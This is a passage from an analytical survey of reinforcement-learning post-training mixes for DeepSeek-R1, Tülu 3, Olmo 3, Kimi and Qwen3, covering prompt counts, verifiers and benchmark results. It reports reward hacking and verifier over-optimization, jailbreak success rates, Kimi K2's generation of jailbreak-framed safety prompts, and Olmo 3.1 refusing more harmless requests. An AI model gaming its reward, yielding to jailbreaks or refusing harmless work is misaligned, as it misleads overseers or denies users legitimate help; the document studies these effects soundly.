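The second stage began with 1,300 steps on reasoning prompts. General prompts and their reward models came in only for the final 400. DeepSeek-AI says it kept most of the first stage's settings, so the following figures assume 32 questions per step:

1,700 × 32 = 54,400 questions drawn in the whole stage

400 × 32 = 12,800 questions drawn in the last 400 steps

In those 400 steps, the model saw less than 19% of the 66,000 general prompts. It would have seen at most 19% if every question had been general, but DeepSeek-AI describes the data as a mixture of reasoning and general prompts, without giving the ratio. If the mixture followed the proportions of the list, about 5,800 of the questions drawn were general prompts, and about 1,050 of those concerned harmlessness.

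| Measure | General prompts' share |
|---|---|
| Published list | 45% |
| Draws in the second stage, upper limit | 24% |
| Draws in the second stage, if the last 400 steps followed the list | 11% |
| Draws in both stages, upper limit, using the estimate of 4,200 steps | 10% |

SFT gave the model far more practice with general requests than reinforcement learning did. Over two or three epochs, the model trained on 177,812 SFT examples about 356,000 to 533,000 times in total. Reinforcement learning used at most 12,800 general questions, or about 205,000 rollouts.

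Within the last 400 steps, though, general prompts probably had a disproportionately large influence. Because a reward model scored them, almost all the general groups would have produced a learning signal, while many reasoning groups would have had only small differences in reward or none. DeepSeek-AI's formula also gives short chat answers the same weight as long math solutions.

### Two reward models and a reason to stop early

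To train the helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek-AI had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of responses to the same request. It instructed DeepSeek-V3 to value answers that were correct, relevant and concise, and to prefer a clarifying question over a guess when a request was ambiguous. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times, with the responses in random order, and the company kept only pairs with a clear average preference. It also matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses across the dataset, so that the reward model would not favor answers just because they were long. The requests, many of them written by people, came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data.

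DeepSeek trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe under its guidelines. The model scores each response individually. During reinforcement learning, each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and its responses received only the corresponding reward. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to limit interference with the reasoning, while the safety model scored both the reasoning and the answer.

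DeepSeek-AI kept this phase short because of reward hacking. In an experiment with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while the trained model's performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, declined. For tasks without a reliable reward, the company used supervised data and ran reinforcement learning for only "hundreds of steps".

The experiment shows that training for preferred answers can damage coding ability even as the model's reward rises. It does not fully establish reward hacking, because people or an independent judge would have to rate the answers to show that they became worse for users. Here chat training harmed reasoning, which is the reverse of the concern about reasoning-heavy mixes, but the result still shows that training in one domain can harm another.

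DeepSeek-AI found two kinds of reward that resisted hacking, namely rules and a judge model that compares an answer with a known correct one. The judge worked well for short, definite answers but less well for long-form writing. The company therefore treats SFT as essential for creative writing and open-ended questions. It deliberately kept chat a small part of reinforcement learning because the rewards for it were weak.

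### Scores after each stage

The intermediate models are called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard measure chat quality by having a language model compare the tested model's answers with another model's. IF-Eval checks whether a response follows explicit instructions, for example about length or format.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1: after cold start | Dev2: after first RL stage | Dev3: after second SFT | Final R1 |
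|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |

In the final stage, scores rose by 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on ArenaHard, but by less than 2 points on each of the two math tests. DeepSeek-AI calls the gains in math and code marginal. That description fits the LiveCodeBench result, but not the 283-point rise on Codeforces.

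DeepSeek did not publish scores from step 1,300, just before it added the general prompts, so the table does not directly show which part of the stage improved chat. The first reinforcement learning stage, which also trained only on reasoning, as this stage did up to that step, raised AlpacaEval by only 5.7 points and lowered ArenaHard by 3.8. Most of the final jump in chat scores probably came from the last 400 steps.

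Part of that jump may have come from training on judgments similar to the benchmark's. DeepSeek-V3 labeled the reward model's pairs using ArenaHard's judging format, and both the reward model and the benchmark judges saw only the final answer. But the AlpacaEval score rose even more, so the shared format cannot explain all of the improvement. A week after its release, the finished model tied for first place with models from OpenAI and Google in the style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between anonymous answers. Dev3 has no such ranking, so the votes don't measure how much the final stage contributed.

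Dev1 and Dev2 are the same model before and after a reasoning stage that rewarded no chat, so comparing them helps show whether reasoning training erodes chat. AIME rose by 15 points over that stage, while the three chat and instruction tests changed by between −3.8 and +5.7. By these measures, reasoning training left chat quality roughly unchanged. The tests score answers by whether another language model prefers them or whether they meet a format, so they would probably miss a change in candor or moral judgment.

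DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on IF-Eval, a test of instruction following, fell from the base model's 58.6 to 46.6 after reasoning-only reinforcement learning. A base model may need a different prompt format, which could explain part of the drop. Over the same run, the score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 20.1 to 30.3. The difference in IF-Eval results between this run and the one with a cold start suggests that even a small round of SFT may help a model keep following instructions during reasoning training. The two runs also differed in length and in the language reward, so the cold start may not be the whole explanation.

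The last stage raised DeepSeek-R1's chat scores on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard above those of DeepSeek-V3, which came from the same base model. Before that stage, Dev3 trailed DeepSeek-V3 by 62.1 to 70.0 on AlpacaEval and by 75.6 to 85.5 on ArenaHard, despite the 177,812 general examples in SFT. The final DeepSeek-R1 remained slightly behind DeepSeek-V3 on IF-Eval, at 83.3 against 86.1.

DeepSeek-R1 was less safe than DeepSeek-V3 in DeepSeek-AI's tests. The company wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English and had GPT-4o label the answers. Without the external filter that the company uses in its own service, 25.2% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were unsafe, compared with 17.6% of DeepSeek-V3's. For questions on family, marital, academic and professional ethics, the rates were 16.9% and 13.1%. The gap was much wider when the questions came with jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get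 around a model's safety training. With jailbreaks, 85.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers were unsafe, compared with 36.4% of DeepSeek-V3's. The company published no safety scores for Dev1, Dev2 or Dev3, so the difference could have arisen in SFT, in the reasoning steps or from too little safety training at the end.

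## Roughly equal shares by domain: Tülu 3 and OLMo 3

Unlike DeepSeek-AI, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, releases its training data in full, so anyone can count the prompts. Ai2 also divides its prompts more evenly across domains. General chat makes up a fifth of the prompts for its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, which trains on chat alongside math and code rather than only in the last steps.

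### Tülu 3: half math, half instructions

Ai2's approach goes back to Tülu 3, a family of chat models built on Meta's Llama 3.1. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term RLVR and used the method as the last stage, after SFT and DPO. Lambert also wrote the textbook cited in earlier sections.

| Source | Prompts | Share | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade-school word problems | 7,473 | 25% | Final number |
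| MATH, competition problems | 7,500 | 25% | Final answer |
| Requests with added constraints | 14,973 | 50% | The constraint |
| Total | 29,946 | 100% | |

The team made the constraint prompts by taking requests from an earlier model's training data and adding rules that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. The verifier checks only these rules, so a useless answer with the right number of paragraphs gets full reward. Lambert and colleagues report cases of over-optimization on these prompts.

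The team trained with PPO and counted the run in episodes, each of which is one response to one prompt. A correct response earned 10 points and a wrong one earned 0. The 8-billion-parameter model's run had 100,000 episodes and the 70-billion-parameter model's had 400,000:

100,000 ÷ 29,946 ≈ 3.3 epochs

400,000 ÷ 29,946 ≈ 13.4 epochs

The released models trained for less than this, because the team tested checkpoints along the way and kept an earlier one from each run.

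Tülu 3's chat and safety data are in the earlier stages, which are much larger. The SFT set has 939,344 prompts, 31 times as many as the RLVR list. Of these, 116,872 (12%) are general conversation, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT. Another 110,983 (12%) concern safety and noncompliance, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, and questions the model should decline for other reasons, such as missing information. Of about 425,000 DPO prompts, 37% are general and 15% concern safety. When the team removed the safety data from SFT, the average score on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores changed little.

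RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6 and its IFEval score from 81.1 to 82.4. Its AlpacaEval score, which this stage did not target, rose by one point. RLVR's effect on safety was small and inconsistent. The 8-billion-parameter model's safety average fell from 87.2 to 85.5, mostly because of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, which tell the model to act as an assistant without rules, while the average of the largest Tülu 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, rose by 1.2 points. DPO had already lowered the smaller model's average by 5.9 points, even though its data included safety prompts.

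Some of the stability in Tülu 3's general capabilities came from the team's choices, although Lambert cites the model as evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't affect those capabilities. Some runs of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval but tended to do worse on other tests. The team released a checkpoint that scored lower on both GSM8K and IFEval. Models with greater KL divergence from their starting point usually had lower average scores. The 70-billion-parameter model stayed very close to its starting point, so its behavior had little chance to change.

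### From OLMo 2 to Olmo 3

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how Ai2 applied the Tülu 3 recipe to its own base models. For the largest, with 32 billion parameters, Ai2 switched from PPO to GRPO, which removed the need for a reward model. Outside researchers repeated the post-training, including two RLVR stages, for *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), using Ai2's commands almost unchanged.

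Olmo 3 extended reinforcement learning to code and general chat. It has a Think version, which reasons before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. Ai2 calls the post-training datasets Dolci and links to them on its *Olmo 3 Post-training* page. Ettinger and colleagues list the sources of the reinforcement learning prompts for both versions.

| Domain | Source | Think | Instruct |
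|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | IF-RLVR | 30,186 | 38,000 |
| Math | OMEGA | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Math | AceReason-Math | 6,602 | none |
| Math | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 3,000 | 14,000 |
| Math | KlearReasoner-MathSub | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Math | DAPO-Math | 2,584 | 7,000 |
| Math | Polaris | none | 14,000 |
| Code | AceCoder | 9,767 | 20,000 |
| Code | KlearReasoner-Code | 8,040 | none |
| Code | SYNTHETIC-2 | 3,000 | none |
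| Code | Nemotron Post-training Code | 2,303 | none |
| General chat | Tülu 3 SFT | 7,129 | 18,955 |
| General chat | WildChat-4.8M | 7,129 | 18,761 |
| General chat | Multi-Subject RLVR | 7,129 | 12,234 |
| Total | | 104,869 | 171,950 |

Adding up each domain gives its share of the prompts:

| Domain | Think prompts | Think share | Instruct prompts | Instruct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 30,186 | 29% | 64,000 | 37% |
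| Instruction following | 30,186 | 29% | 38,000 | 22% |
| Code | 23,110 | 22% | 20,000 | 12% |
| General chat | 21,387 | 20% | 49,950 | 29% |

In the Think list, math and instruction following have exactly the same number of prompts, and so do the three chat sources. The team evidently set these sizes on purpose. Neither list contains agent tasks, although the Instruct model learned to call tools from 227,579 SFT examples.

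Other developers have reused the lists. For example, JetBrains took math prompts from both for Mellum 2, according to *Mellum2 Technical Report*.

### What counts as general chat

A third of the Think model's chat prompts are exam questions from Multi-Subject RLVR, a dataset of college-level questions with objective answers written by experts in each subject. These questions make up a quarter of the Instruct model's chat prompts.

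Another third comes from Tülu 3's SFT data. GPT-4.1 rewrote these prompts for clarity and extracted a reference answer for each. A small Qwen model then answered every prompt eight times, and the team scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how many words it shared with the reference. The team dropped prompts with an average score below 0.1 or above 0.8 to remove noisy and overly difficult ones. The lower limit could also remove some creative requests, since two good poems on the same subject may share few words.

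The WildChat prompts are the closest to everyday use. They include ambiguous requests, changes of topic and political debates. The team kept only English prompts that did not require reasoning such as math or code. These prompts make up 6.8% of the Think list and 10.9% of the Instruct list.

WildChat also contains a lot of role-play. In an intermediate set of 57,819 general prompts, the name Natsuki appeared 1,284 times, Monika 1,243 times and Sayori 1,076 times. All three are characters in the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club*. The team capped each character at 10 prompts. Without the cap, role-play from a few users would have made up a noticeable part of the model's chat training. The team then manually removed the remaining prompts about math and code.

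### Five ways to score a response

Olmo 3 uses five kinds of scoring, which Ettinger and colleagues call verifiers even where a judge model gives the score.

| Type | Method | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Math | Compares the answer with a reference, using algebra software | 0 or 1 |
| Code | Runs the program against tests | Fraction of tests passed, or 1 only if all pass |
| Instruction following | Checks up to five constraints | 1 only if all are met |
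| Chat with a reference | A judge model compares the response with a reference answer | 0 to 1 |
| Open-ended chat | A judge model scores the response alone | 0 to 1 |

The exam questions and the rewritten Tülu 3 prompts have reference answers, so the open-ended prompts likely come from WildChat. That means probably only about 7% of the prompts in the Think list have responses scored purely on a judge's opinion of their quality.

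The judge is Qwen3 32B, an Alibaba model, with its reasoning mode turned off. The published instructions for scoring against a reference list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity and level of detail as criteria, and require full marks for any valid alternative to the reference. They do not mention safety or ethics, so the standard for scoring a response to a moral question comes from the reference answer and the judge's own training.

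The team also tried verifiers for puzzles and for response length, but dropped them because they did not improve test scores.

### Filtering and choosing the mix

Before training the 7-billion-parameter Think model, the team had its DPO checkpoint attempt each prompt eight times and removed prompts it solved six or more times (a pass rate above 62.5%). Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty. A prompt that the model solves half the time has a 14% chance of being removed, and one that it solves three quarters of the time has a 32% chance of staying.

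The team reused this filtered list for the 32-billion-parameter Think model to save time and computing power, although a larger model would solve more of the prompts easily. During that run, the team relied on refilling batches to replace groups in which every response earned the same reward. For the Instruct model, the team chose easier math and code datasets and skipped the difficulty filter.

The team could not test every combination of datasets, so it trained on individual datasets, starting from an intermediate SFT checkpoint, and tracked test scores over the first 500 to 1,000 steps. It also ran occasional mixed experiments to check that training stayed stable. For the final list, it took the most promising datasets, gave more weight to the better ones and used roughly equal amounts from each domain. Math and instruction following received slightly more because they had seemed most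 effective in the individual runs. The team also halved the number of problems from eight OMEGA types that were especially hard for the model.

Equal shares were therefore a reasonable default, but the team never showed that they were the best choice. Its DPO experiments suggest that giving a domain a larger share of the data doesn't always improve results in that domain. Adding more code prompts to the preference data lowered the score on HumanEval+, a coding test, from 68.5 to 51.7, and adding more chat prompts slightly lowered the AlpacaEval score. Those experiments used preference pairs, so the results may differ for reinforcement learning.

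### How much of each list the runs used

Ettinger and colleagues report the step counts and batch sizes needed to calculate epochs. Each prompt had eight rollouts. The row for Olmo 3.1, which extended the 32-billion-parameter Think run, is based on the assumption that the batch size did not change.

| Run | Steps | Prompts per step | Prompts in batches | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 1,400 | 64 | 89,600 | 0.85 |
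| Think 32B | 750 | 128 | 96,000 | 0.92 |
| Think 32B, Olmo 3.1 | 2,300 | 128 | 294,400 | 2.8 |
| Instruct 7B | 450 | 64 | 28,800 | 0.17 |

These figures leave out the groups that the team discarded because every response in the group earned the same reward, so the true number of passes over the data is somewhat higher.

The Instruct list has 2.6 times as many WildChat prompts as the Think list, but the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model probably trained on fewer of them. If the batches followed the proportions of the lists, the Instruct model trained on about 3,100 and the Think model of the same size on about 6,100.

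A domain's weight in the loss is harder to determine. Ettinger and colleagues write that they divide the loss by the number of tokens in the whole batch, but their formula divides by the number of tokens in one prompt's group. Only the first method would give short chat answers less weight than long math solutions. Readers should be able to use the team's released code and logs to check which method it used and to measure response lengths by domain.

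### Mixed training and single-domain training

To test whether mixing domains protects skills outside each one, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Think model on instruction following alone. As its IFEval score rose, its AlpacaEval score tended to fall. A model trained on the full mix reached a similar IFEval score and kept a high AlpacaEval score. Ettinger and colleagues credit the judge's reward with keeping the chat responses well formed. That is plausible, but the full mix also added math and code. Training on the same mix without chat would show how much the chat prompts contributed.

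Mixed training also produced lower rewards in each domain than training on that domain alone, but test scores were no lower. The team suggests that a model training on several domains has less chance to exploit the weaknesses of any one verifier. In a separate experiment that started directly from the base model, each domain again improved less with mixed training than with training on that domain alone.

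The team ran the same kind of reinforcement learning from both the SFT and the DPO checkpoints. On tests that reinforcement learning did not improve, the model that started from DPO often did better, and it kept its lead on AlpacaEval throughout the run. This is direct evidence that some chat behavior learned earlier can survive reinforcement learning, at least when the training mix includes chat.

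In the finished models, chat scores did not always hold up.

| Model | AlpacaEval after SFT | After DPO | After RL | Safety after SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| Think 32B | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 |
| Instruct 7B | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Instruct 32B (Olmo 3.1) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

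Reinforcement learning lowered AlpacaEval scores in three of these four models, by as much as 9.9 points, even though 20% to 29% of the prompts were general chat. A lower score does not necessarily mean worse answers. Ettinger and colleagues say that the test encourages an over-optimized style, and that they dislike the style of some models that do well on it.

### Where the safety data enters

Neither Olmo 3 list has a safety category. As with Tülu 3, the labeled safety data is in SFT and DPO, and most of it comes from the same three datasets.

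| Model | Safety prompts in SFT | Share | Safety prompts in DPO | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 110,983 | 12% | 63,695 | 15% |
| Olmo 3 Think | 89,642 | 4% | 11,881 | 6% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 110,295 | 5% | 26,671 | 10% |

The Think row gives the SFT count for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on about 3,400 fewer examples. The SFT shares understate the variety of the safety data, because the team repeated many math and code prompts with different answers.

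After SFT, the Think models scored about 25 points lower on safety than the Instruct models. One reason may be that DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning and answers for the Think models' safety prompts. DeepSeek-AI's own tests had found R1 less safe than its predecessor, and the Think models could have learned from its responses to comply with some harmful requests.

Some safety prompts may also have entered reinforcement learning through the Tülu 3 part of the chat data. Outside math and code, about 24% of Tülu 3's SFT prompts concern safety. If the team sampled evenly from the prompts outside math and code, and its filters removed safety prompts at the same rate as others, the Think list would contain about 1,700 safety prompts, or 1.6% of the total. Ettinger and colleagues do not say whether they removed such prompts. The reference answers to these prompts would often be refusals, and the judge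 would then reward refusing.

### Longer training on the same prompts

For Olmo 3.1, Ai2 continued the 32-billion-parameter Think run from 750 to 2,300 steps without changing the prompt list. This took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, according to Data Phoenix, a news site. The team stopped because of limited computing power, before performance had leveled off.

| Test | After 750 steps | After 2,300 steps |
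|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition math | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| IFBench, instruction following | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety average | 68.8 | 83.6 |

The extension returned AlpacaEval to its score after SFT, erasing what remained of the chat gain from DPO. Over the same steps, the safety average rose by almost 15 points. The model refused 71.7% of harmful jailbreak requests, up from 25.6%, but it also answered fewer harmless requests written in the same style, 92.3% instead of 99.7%.

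Safety prompts mixed into the chat data could explain part of this rise. If the estimate of 1,700 is right, the longer run used such prompts about 4,800 times, up from about 1,600 in the original run. Better instruction following could also have changed how the model handles jailbreaks. Searching the public list would show whether the safety prompts are there, but measuring their effect would require a run without them.

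AIML-TUDA, an outside machine learning lab at the Technical University of Darmstadt, saw a similar pattern in the smaller model. Its *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* continues training the original 7-billion-parameter Think model on the same prompts for 1,850 steps, or roughly one more epoch. The lab reports better instruction following and safety, so the gains at 32 billion parameters are less likely to have been a chance result of one run.

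The lab uses this model as a comparison for one trained on a different mix. AIML-TUDA's *OlmoLogic 7B Think* was trained on equal parts of the Think list and logic tasks, in which the model must write a short program that separates positive examples from negative ones. Running the program determines the reward. The added tasks halve the share of every original domain, so general chat falls from about 20% to 10% of the mix and WildChat from about 7% to 3%.

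## Categories named but few counts given: Kimi and Qwen

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, and Alibaba's Qwen team name their task categories and explain how they chose and scored the prompts. Unlike Ai2, which publishes its full prompt lists, they seldom say how large each category is. Their descriptions still show which kinds of request they exclude from reinforcement learning, and Qwen's figures give a rough idea of how often one run repeated its prompts.

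### The questions Kimi k1.5 did not train on

Kimi k1.5 is a reasoning model that accepts text and images. Moonshot AI presented it in January 2025, the same month as DeepSeek-R1. According to *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025), the reinforcement learning prompts had to cover many subjects, range from easy to hard, and have answers that a verifier could check reliably. The team tagged each prompt by subject to keep the subjects in balance. To measure difficulty, it had an SFT version of the model answer each prompt ten times and recorded how often the answer was right.

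Because answers had to be checkable, the team removed multiple-choice questions, true-or-false questions and proofs, on which a model can earn the reward without sound reasoning. It then had a model guess the answers to the remaining general questions without reasoning, and dropped every question the model got right within eight guesses. A four-option question would rarely survive this test, since eight random guesses include the right option 1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 90% of the time. DeepSeek-AI, by contrast, used only multiple-choice questions for science, so "STEM" refers to different kinds of questions in the two recipes.

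These rules also exclude requests for advice, which have no answer to check. Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5 to handle such requests mainly in supervised fine-tuning, the only stage for which the company gives counts by domain.

| SFT domain, text only | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General question answering | 500,000 | 54% |
| Coding | 200,000 | 22% |
| Math and science | 200,000 | 22% |
| Long documents | 20,000 | 2% |
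| Creative writing | 5,000 | 0.5% |
| Sum of the rows | 925,000 | 100% |

The company rounds the total to 1 million and adds another million examples that combine text with images. For question answering and writing, human annotators produced a first set of examples, then ranked the responses of a model trained on that set and edited the best ones. For math and code, the team kept model-written answers that passed automatic checks.

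### Sampling that follows the model's mistakes

Even a full prompt list would not show how often Kimi k1.5 was trained on each domain, because some problems were sampled more often than others. Training began with easier problems and moved to harder ones. The team also tracked the model's success rate on each problem, s, and sampled problems in proportion to 1 − s, so a problem the model solved 10% of the time came up nine times as often as one it solved 90% of the time.

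This rule also changes the balance between domains. In a hypothetical list with equal numbers of math and code prompts, if the model solves each math prompt 80% of the time and each code prompt 40% of the time, code gets 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75% of the draws. If the model's success rate on code later rises to 80%, code's share falls to 50%, even though the list is the same.

However, the rule gives the highest probability to problems that the model never solves, which produce no learning signal. Starting with easier problems reduces this waste early in the run, when the model would fail most of the hard ones.

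### Tests, answer checking and images

Many programming problems on the web come without test cases, so Moonshot AI generated its own. For each problem, the model wrote a program that produced 50 test inputs, and the team ran ten solutions already known to be correct on each of them. It kept a test if at least seven of the ten solutions agreed on the output, and kept the problem if at least nine passed all the remaining tests. The company reports what happened to a sample of 1,000 contest problems:

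- 614 could be scored by a plain comparison of outputs.
- 463 of those had a generator that produced at least 40 valid tests.
- 323 entered the training set.

About a third of the sample passed the filter, but the company does not say how many problems it put through it in total.

Math answers pose a different difficulty because the same quantity can be written in many ways. Kimi Team and colleagues trained two reward models to check responses against the reference answer, each on about 800,000 examples. One returned a score directly and was right 84.4% of the time in manual spot checks. The other reasoned step by step first and was right 98.5% of the time, so the team used it in training. The reward model serves as a verifier here, so its use does not show whether the training mix contained open-ended prompts.

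The image tasks fall into three groups. Real-world images include science diagrams, charts and photographs whose location the model has to guess. Computer-generated scenes train spatial and geometric reasoning. The last group is text, code and tables turned into images, so that the model answers the same way whether a user types a question or sends a screenshot of it. Moonshot AI gives no counts for any of the three groups.

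### Qwen3: 3,995 prompts for reasoning

Qwen3, from May 2025, can reason before answering or reply at once, depending on a setting. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes four stages of training after pretraining for the two largest Qwen3 models.

| Stage | Method | Content | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | SFT | Math, code, logic and science problems with long reasoning | None |
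| Reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Hard problems, each with a verifier | 3,995 prompts |
| Thinking mode fusion | SFT | Responses with and without reasoning, including creative writing and role-play | None |
| General | Reinforcement learning | Instructions, formats, open-ended requests, tools and specialized uses | More than 20 kinds of task |

For the cold start, the team used an older Qwen model to remove questions that were hard to verify, such as requests for general text, and questions that the older model could answer without reasoning. The reasoning stage used 3,995 prompts, while Ai2's prompt set for Olmo 3 Think is 26 times as large. The team chose prompts that were new to the model, as hard as possible but still learnable, and spread over many subfields. It says the stage focuses on math and coding but does not break the prompts down by domain.

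In this stage, the score of the flagship model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1 to 85.1 over 170 steps. The number of passes over the list is

170 × prompts per step ÷ 3,995

The Qwen team does not publish the number of prompts per step and says only that a large batch helped. Batch sizes from other recipes give a range:

| Prompts per step | Prompts drawn | Passes over the list |
|---|---|---|
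| 32, as in DeepSeek-R1 | 5,440 | 1.4 |
| 128, as in Olmo 3 Think 32B | 21,760 | 5.4 |
| 256, as in Mellum 2 | 43,520 | 10.9 |
| 512, a hypothetical larger batch | 87,040 | 21.8 |

A large batch makes the table's lower rows more likely, so the model probably saw each problem at least five times and perhaps more than twenty. The team also trained off-policy, updating the model on rollouts from a slightly older version of itself. If the team made several updates on each batch of rollouts and counted each update as a step, the run made fewer passes over the problems than the table shows.

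Even with 512 prompts per step, the run would have drawn slightly fewer prompts than Ai2's run for its 7-billion-parameter Think model, which drew 89,600. The short list of prompts mainly reduced variety. Repetition matters less in RL than in SFT because the model writes new attempts each time instead of copying a fixed answer.

The team also reports that using many rollouts per prompt helped, which fits its preference for hard problems. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has a 28% chance of including at least one success, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance.

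### Qwen3's general stage

The Qwen team applied the next round of SFT to the model from the reasoning stage, whereas DeepSeek-AI went back to the base model at this point. Qwen3's two largest models therefore retain weight changes from reasoning-only reinforcement learning, unlike the released DeepSeek-R1. But Qwen3 is still a weak test of whether chat behavior survives such training, because much of its chat training came afterward.

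The general stage has five goals: following instructions, keeping to required formats, matching people's preferences on open-ended requests, using tools over several turns, and handling specialized tasks such as answering from retrieved documents. Safety is not a listed goal, although the preference data could include safety examples. The rewards come from three sources. Rules check formats and explicit instructions. An older Qwen model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares responses with a reference answer where one exists. A reward model trained on human preferences scores everything else.

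The more than 20 tasks are kinds of work, each with its own scoring criteria. One kind might have 100 prompts and another 50,000. Without prompt counts, sampling ratios or step counts for this stage, readers can't tell whether open-ended requests made up 5% of it or half.

Together, the last two stages raised some test scores for Qwen3-32B, the smaller of the two models, and lowered others. With reasoning turned on, ArenaHard rose from 86.8 to 93.8 and IFEval from 73.0 to 85.0, while AIME 2024 fell from 83.8 to 81.4 and LiveCodeBench from 68.4 to 65.7. The Qwen Team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened some of the model's specialized abilities, and accepted the trade-off. The comparison starts after the reasoning stage, so it does not measure how that stage affected chat.

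The other six Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, did not go through the four stages. They were first trained to imitate responses from larger Qwen3 models and then trained by on-policy distillation, which took about a tenth of the GPU hours of the four stages. Qwen3-8B, for example, learned from the larger models' behavior, so the 3,995 prompts affected it only through those models.

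### Kimi K2: more categories, and the model as its own judge

Moonshot AI widened its mix with Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) lists tasks in math, science and logic, following complex instructions, faithfulness to sources, competitive programming, software engineering and safety. The logic tasks include Sudoku and Morse code. A judge model checks faithfulness by looking for factual claims that the context doesn't support. The software engineering tasks come from GitHub issues and pull requests and include tests to run.

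People wrote the initial safety prompts, which covered risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. One model then rewrote them as jailbreaks, framed for example as role-play or academic discussion. The target model answered, and a judge marked whether the attack had succeeded. Neither DeepSeek-AI nor Ai2 describes producing its reinforcement learning prompts this way.

The report doesn't give the number of agent tasks. Its large numbers describe SFT data and infrastructure capacity. For SFT, the company collected more than 3,000 real tools and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones to produce tens of thousands of examples of tool use. Its infrastructure can run over 10,000 sandboxes, or isolated computers for executing code, at the same time.

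For creative writing and other open-ended requests, Kimi K2 writes several responses and judges them itself, comparing them in pairs against written rubrics. Some rubrics state the general values that Moonshot AI wants in an assistant, some block known ways of gaming the judge, and annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request. The company acknowledges that the rubrics may favor confident answers even where a question is ambiguous or subjective. This is a serious limitation for personal or moral advice, where an honest answer often includes doubt.

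Moonshot AI also keeps updating the judge during training, using rollouts from tasks with verifiable rewards. It expects practice at recognizing correct answers to improve the judge's more subjective judgments. However, recognizing a correct calculation is quite different from judging whether a letter is kind. Testing the idea would require a second run without these updates to the judge.

Self-judging may help preserve the model's behavior from before reinforcement learning, but it could also exaggerate the model's earlier style. The judge learned its preferences in SFT, and the Kimi Team lets it weigh most rubrics against those preferences.

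To reduce forgetting more directly, the company also adds a loss term during reinforcement learning that trains Kimi K2 to imitate a set of hand-picked, high-quality examples. The company credits this term with better performance across a broader range of domains. If Kimi K2 keeps its conversational manner through reinforcement learning, this continued imitation may be part of the reason. A list of prompts and rewards would not include these examples, and the company doesn't disclose how many there are or how heavily the term is weighted.

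### Kimi K2.5: images, agents and brevity

*Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) organizes reinforcement learning by ability, such as knowledge, reasoning, coding and agent work, and mixes text and images within each. Rules score reasoning and agent tasks. Judge models apply Moonshot AI's own criteria, including helpfulness, level of detail and the look of finished products. They now score coding and search agents as well as chat, on top of the rule-based rewards, so a prompt labeled "coding" can also train the model to meet these criteria.

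The report gives no prompt counts for these abilities. Its description of the loss also doesn't match its formula, in the same way as Olmo 3's, so it is unclear how much weight long agent tasks get relative to short chats.

Some agent tasks also produce far more text than the model trains on. In Moonshot AI's "agent swarm", one copy of the model divides a job among helper copies that work in parallel. Only the coordinating copy is trained, and text from the frozen helpers does not enter the loss. The company wrote prompts for this that call for searching many sources at once or following several lines of reasoning, but don't tell the model to divide the work. Early in training, it also rewarded the model for creating helpers and for the subtasks they finished, then reduced both rewards to zero.

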